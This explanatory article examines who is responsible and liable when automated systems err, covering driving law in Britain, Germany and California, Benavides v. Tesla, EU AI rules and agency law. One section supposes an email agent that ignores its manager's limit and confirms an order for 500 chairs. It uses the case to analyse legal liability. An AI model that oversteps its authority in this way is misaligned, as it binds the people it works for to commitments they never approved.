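### One wrong answer, several verdicts

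The table shows how these positions apply to the remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. None of these philosophers wrote about the incident, so the applications are inferred from their reasoning.

| Position | Who is responsible | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap (Matthias, Sparrow) | The assistant, who could have answered differently, so there is no gap | Whether the assistant could see enough to answer correctly |
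| Control beforehand (Wood) | The people at Waymo who let one answer release a stopped car | Whether they could foresee wrong answers |
| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven) | Anyone in the chain who properly understood what was at stake | Whether there was such a person |
| Moral crumple zone (Elish) | Not the assistant alone, if the assistant had little control | The view, the time and the workload |
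| Delegation (Porter) | Those who sent the car out and those who designed and approved the system | Whether the purpose justified the risk |
| Only people can answer (Bryson, Battaglia) | People, and for Bryson perhaps the company, but not the car | Who made which decision |

Nobody in the table blames the car, and even Porter's case for machine responsibility applies only to future systems. The main disagreement is over how to divide the blame between the assistant and Waymo. The case against Waymo is fairly strong. It had recalled its cars over school buses a month earlier, so it knew how serious a mistake about a bus could be, and the car could have waited. The case against the assistant can't be settled without knowing what the camera images showed and how long the assistant had to look at them. If the images were clear and there was no hurry, the assistant deserves a good share of the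 blame too.

Wood would also disagree with Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven about whether the car was under control when it drove off. Wood would say it was, because the car followed the rule people had made, which was to act on the answer. Under their tracking condition, it probably wasn't, because the car had stopped for a good reason and drove on while that reason still applied.

That difference affects what Waymo should change. Under Wood's reasoning, Waymo could keep the rule and train its assistants better. To satisfy the tracking condition, the car might have to stay stopped while it detects the stop arms, whatever the assistant says. It would then sometimes get stuck facing a parked bus with a broken stop arm, and Waymo would have to send somebody to move the car.

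## Statutes and judgments on who is liable

Courts have to decide who pays for an injury even when philosophers still dispute who is to blame. The newer laws on automated driving divide responsibility largely by phase of the drive. A person may be free to look away while the system drives inside its domain, must take over when the system signals, and has an ordinary driver's responsibilities after that. Each law settles only part of the matter, since a person can be immune from prosecution without the victim being compensated, and an insurer can be required to pay without anyone deciding who was at fault.

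### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government judges whether a vehicle can drive itself in particular locations and circumstances. The vehicle passes the test if it can travel there safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching in order to step in. Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company or person with general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single traffic infraction.

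Some cars will still need a person on board, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*. This person is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence. The immunity covers only the way the car drives, so it doesn't protect a user who is drunk or hasn't paid a toll. According to the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, users must stay awake in the driving seat, but they may use a built-in screen, which switches off when they need to take over.

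The car can end the immunity with a *transition demand*, a request to take control within a set period. Suppose the period is ten seconds and the car hits a cyclist:

- **After 6 seconds, with the user still not in control:** the user is immune.
- **After 6 seconds, when the user took over at 4:** the user is now the driver. The immunity still applies if the collision resulted from something the car did earlier and the user drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.
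- **After 12 seconds, when the user did nothing:** the immunity has ended, unless the collision happened because the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response.

On this reading, a user who responds quickly loses the stronger protection sooner than one who waits. Few users would consider this while reacting to a cyclist ahead, though their lawyers would in any later case.

The rule for leaving the domain is more generous. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user who has the feature on outside its authorised locations and circumstances loses the immunity only if they deliberately interfered with the car's equipment to make that possible, or knew that someone else had. If the car leaves its domain and nobody notices, the user is still immune. That seems fair, since the user had no duty to watch the road.

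A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The person in the driving seat can claim too, but a conventional policy doesn't cover the injuries of someone who was driving the car themselves. A change of control half a second before a crash could therefore decide whether an injured user receives anything.

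### London's taxis before the Act takes effect

Nobody in Britain can use the new immunity yet, because the government can't authorise a vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would present the statement in 2027. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

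Uber and the British company Wayve have offered automated rides in London since September 2026, with a safety driver at the wheel. A permit scheme for driverless services has existed since May, but Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that nobody has used it. The cars have ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver. That driver remains legally responsible for the journey, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London*.

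Having a safety driver in the car may make compensation harder for a victim to get. The 2018 Act covers a car only when nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it, and a safety driver's job is to monitor it. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the law firm Anthony Gold, concludes that the insurer's automatic liability probably doesn't apply to these taxis. An injured pedestrian would then have to prove that the driver was negligent or that the product was defective. This is the firm's reading of the Act, not a court ruling.

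### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), has separate rules for cars with and without a driver. Under the 2017 rules, a person who switches on an automated driving function is still legally the driver. The driver may look away from the road but has to stay alert enough to take back control without delay.

In Germany, a driver must take back control even without a request from the car if the driver notices, or obvious circumstances should have made the driver notice, that the conditions for using the function no longer hold. A driver who kept reading through a sudden snowstorm could therefore be at fault there, while a British user-in-charge who did the same would be immune until the car issued a transition demand and the transition period ended.

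The 2021 law lets a car drive with no driver inside an approved operating area. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes three stages of approval. The federal motor authority approves the vehicle, a state authority or the motorway company approves the area, and the vehicle is then registered. The car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it reaches the edge of the area or a limit of its own system, or if it loses its radio link.

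Each such car needs a *technical supervisor*, a named person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres, but who doesn't have to watch the car constantly. If a lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car stops safely, proposes a manoeuvre and sends data about the scene. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and it wouldn't endanger traffic.

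If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse it. This rule is sensible, but it protects against bad advice only if the car can recognise the danger. The Waymo car in Austin sent a query about the school bus because it could not interpret with confidence what its sensors detected.

The text that Germany notified to the European Commission raises the possibility that a remote driver, as distinct from a supervisor, could take over where a car's operating area ends. According to the text, the autonomous driving law doesn't cover this, because that law is based on the assumption that a system does the driving.

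The most important person for compensation is the vehicle's *holder*, roughly whoever keeps it and pays to run it. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, the holder is liable even when not at fault. When an automated function is involved, this liability is limited to €10 million for personal injury and €2 million for property damage, double the usual limits. Drivers are liable unless they can show that they weren't negligent. The supervisor doesn't count as a driver and is liable only under general tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

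The Library of Congress (2021) reports that holders must take out additional insurance for the supervisor, while CMS finds no compulsory insurance specific to automated vehicles. The scheme is in force, and Kizilirmak (2026) confirms in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that Germany already permits robotaxis in principle.

### Traffic tickets in California

In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, they have been able to cite the company that operates or makes the car. Auto motor und sport's *Kalifornien schließt die Knöllchen-Lücke* describes this change and several related rules, including requirements that operators answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and that cars already inside an emergency zone leave within two minutes. During the San Francisco blackout,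 emergency staff had waited far longer than 30 seconds for Waymo to answer.

Koopman doubts that a fine of a few hundred dollars will worry a large company. He thinks it matters more whether the state publishes the violations or uses them to justify stricter conditions. California's DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it. This power is probably stronger than a fine, because a fine doesn't change where or in what conditions the company's vehicles may drive themselves.

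None of this compensates an injured person, who still has to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

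Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee was responsible for watching the road throughout. Tesla intended Autopilot's steering function for motorways and similar roads without cross-traffic, but drivers could also use it elsewhere. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented this and done more to keep drivers attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages against Tesla:

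| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation is one third. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

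In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026. In *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urges the court not to create a duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment thrown out. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's own share of the compensation.

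The verdict shows that a maker can owe damages for use outside a system's suitable conditions even when the driver was plainly careless. It doesn't establish that every maker has to build an external block, because it doesn't separate the missing road restriction from the other complaints about Autopilot. A jury's verdict also doesn't bind other courts, and a ruling on appeal would carry much more weight with them.

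Britain is also trying to prevent this kind of misuse through marketing law. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that regulations reserving certain terms for authorised self-driving vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027. The rules may reduce confusion among buyers, but they won't stop a feature from switching on where it shouldn't.

### Intended purpose in the European Union

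The EU's AI Act (2024) bases its duties on a system's *intended purpose*, which is the use, including the conditions of use, that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle rules.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stop button alone is therefore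 not enough, although the Act doesn't specify how much time a person needs to use it well.

A deployer can also take on a provider's duties. If a company buys a general-purpose email agent and sets it to rank job applicants, the new purpose makes the agent high-risk, and the company becomes its provider under Article 25. The company must then meet the Act's requirements for design, documentation and testing.

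A hospital's position is less clear when it uses an eye-screening device on patients outside the device's intended use. The rule about making a system high-risk doesn't fit, because the device was already high-risk. The Act also treats an organisation as a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, but the hospital may not have changed the software. At the least, it would breach its duty to follow the instructions.

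The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Breaking the AI Act can lead to fines, but victims need another law to claim compensation. The Product Liability Directive (2024) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. People can claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data without proving negligence. They have to show a defect, but courts can presume one in some cases, such as when the maker fails to disclose evidence. A company can't claim under the directive if its email agent deletes its business records.

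Two of the directive's rules matter particularly at the boundary. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court considers how people can reasonably be expected to use it, so instructions forbidding a common misuse may not protect the maker. If a defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury, the maker's liability to the victim isn't reduced. Under the directive, a maker found liable on facts like those in *Benavides* would owe the victims full compensation but no punitive damages. It could then try to recover part of the compensation from the driver.

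### When an AI agent exceeds its authority

Suppose a manager tells an email agent to handle only internal meetings, and it uses the manager's work address to confirm an order for 500 chairs. If a human assistant had done this, a court would distinguish two kinds of authority. *Actual authority* covers what the principal (the person or company the assistant acts for) has told the assistant to do, or what the assistant can reasonably believe the principal wants. Here it doesn't cover buying chairs. *Apparent authority* covers what the seller reasonably believes the assistant is allowed to do, because of something the principal has said or done.

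The supplier never saw the manager's instruction. If the company had let the assistant confirm earlier orders, the supplier could reasonably believe this one was genuine too, and the company would have to honour it. The company would not have to honour it if the supplier knew of the limit, or if the order was so strange that any supplier would have checked. The company could also become bound later by keeping the chairs, which lawyers call *ratification*.

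An AI agent doesn't fit agency law exactly, because it isn't a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. A company is normally bound by messages it sends with its own tools, so the result is often the same as if the program were a legal agent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed it.

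A human assistant who ignored instructions may owe the employer damages. A company can't recover damages from software, so it has to bear the loss itself or recover it from the developer if their contract allows that.

Decided cases mostly hold companies to what their software did:

- ***State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972):** a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated after the customer had already had an accident.
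- ***Quoine v. B2C2* (2020):** Singapore's highest court upheld automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, it considered what the programmer knew.
- ***Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024):** a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

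None of these cases involved an agent that had broken an explicit limit set by its principal. *Moffatt* comes closest to involving a modern AI agent, but it concerned misleading information rather than an unauthorised contract, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

If the manager taps "approve" without reading the order, the approval would normally still count as actual authority. This is less certain when the request hid something important, as in the experiment where an ordinary-looking file contained the raw invoice rows.

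### A device that diagnoses alone

When software only advises a doctor, the doctor is usually still responsible for the diagnosis, but when a device reads photographs on its own, no doctor has that responsibility. The American Medical Association's policy holds that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment are best placed to manage liability for a system failure or misdiagnosis, and must accept it. They should do so through measures such as insurance and in their contracts with users. If an organisation requires doctors to use a system and so prevents them from reducing its risks, the policy puts the liability on that organisation.

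This is a professional body's position, not law, and doctors have an obvious interest in it. But it addresses a real problem for patients. Even a device that performs as its maker stated will miss some cases, as IDx-DR did in its trial, and a patient it misses could lose their sight. That patient might find it hard to prove negligence or a defect. They could more easily find someone who will pay if the maker accepts liability for misdiagnosis, as IDx-DR's maker does by contract.

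Such a promise is unlikely to cover everything the clinic does. The clinic may well be negligent if staff use the device to screen a patient with blurred vision, whom its intended use excludes, or if the device refers a patient to a specialist and nobody books the appointment.

### The rules compared

The table separates the phases, although several of these rules were not written with them in mind.

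| Regime | Inside the domain | During handover | Outside the domain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 Act | User immune from driving offences | User immune until the transition period ends | User immune unless involved in tampering | Immunity expected in late 2027 |
| Britain, 2018 Act | Insurer pays, then recovers | Insurer pays if the car was driving itself | Open to argument | In force, but doubtful with a safety driver |
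| Germany, with a driver | Driver may look away; holder liable without fault | Driver must take over without delay | Driver at fault if the exit was obvious | In force since 2017 |
| Germany, driverless | Holder liable without fault | Supervisor judges manoeuvres | Car must stop safely | In force since 2021 |
| California, traffic violations | Company receives the citation | No driver on board | Company cited; DMV can restrict it | In force since July 2026 |
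| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Not at issue | No request to take over at issue | Driver 67%, maker 33% | On appeal in August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider and deployer share duties | Overseers must be able to intervene | Deployer may become provider | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Maker pays for defects | Maker pays if the handover design is defective | Foreseeable misuse counts | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
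| US agency law, for AI agents | Principal bound | Approval normally gives authority | Principal bound if authority was apparent | Settled for people, applied by analogy to AI |
| American Medical Association | Developer should accept liability | Not addressed | Not addressed | Policy, not law |

### The seconds of a handover

No law in the table sets a general length for a handover. German law requires "sufficient" time, and Britain's Act requires a period long enough for the user to prepare and take control. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, but the UK government notes that a broader draft UN regulation leaves the manufacturer to set and justify the period. According to the UK government's *Automated Vehicles*, Britain's draft safety principles leave handovers to later rules.

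Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, but that average measures only how quickly people take over. With a fixed minimum, users and courts would at least know when responsibility changes. A flexible minimum could suit the situation better, but people might then dispute after each crash whether the period had been long enough.

Anyone claiming the British immunity in court will have to prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period hadn't run out. This would be very hard without the car's data. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats access to that data as one of the main unresolved issues for insurers. Even with the data, a court that looked only at the timing could blame the user for a crash they had little control over.

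### An exit nobody noticed

Suppose a car's domain excludes heavy snow. Light snow becomes heavy, but the sensors don't detect the change and the car issues no request to take over. It slides into another vehicle while the person in the driving seat is reading.

In Britain that person would be immune from prosecution for the way the car drove. The victims would claim from the car's insurer, but the insurer might argue that the car needed monitoring outside its domain and so wasn't "driving itself" under the 2018 test. In Germany the driver's fault would depend on whether the snow was obvious, and the statute doesn't define how obvious it must be to a driver who is allowed to look away. Under the new EU directive, the victims would have a fairly strong argument that the car was defective, because the limit the maker set shows that the company knew heavy snow was dangerous.

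Victims would still have to show that the car had left its domain. Its own log might be little help, because a system that doesn't detect heavy snow can't record when the snow took the car outside that domain. Germany's rules for driverless cars partly address this problem. The holder has to store data on the weather and the car's position and speed when an event such as an accident occurs, and injured people can demand the data they need for a claim. But if the weather data come from the sensors that missed the snow, victims will need another source, such as a weather station or another driver's camera.
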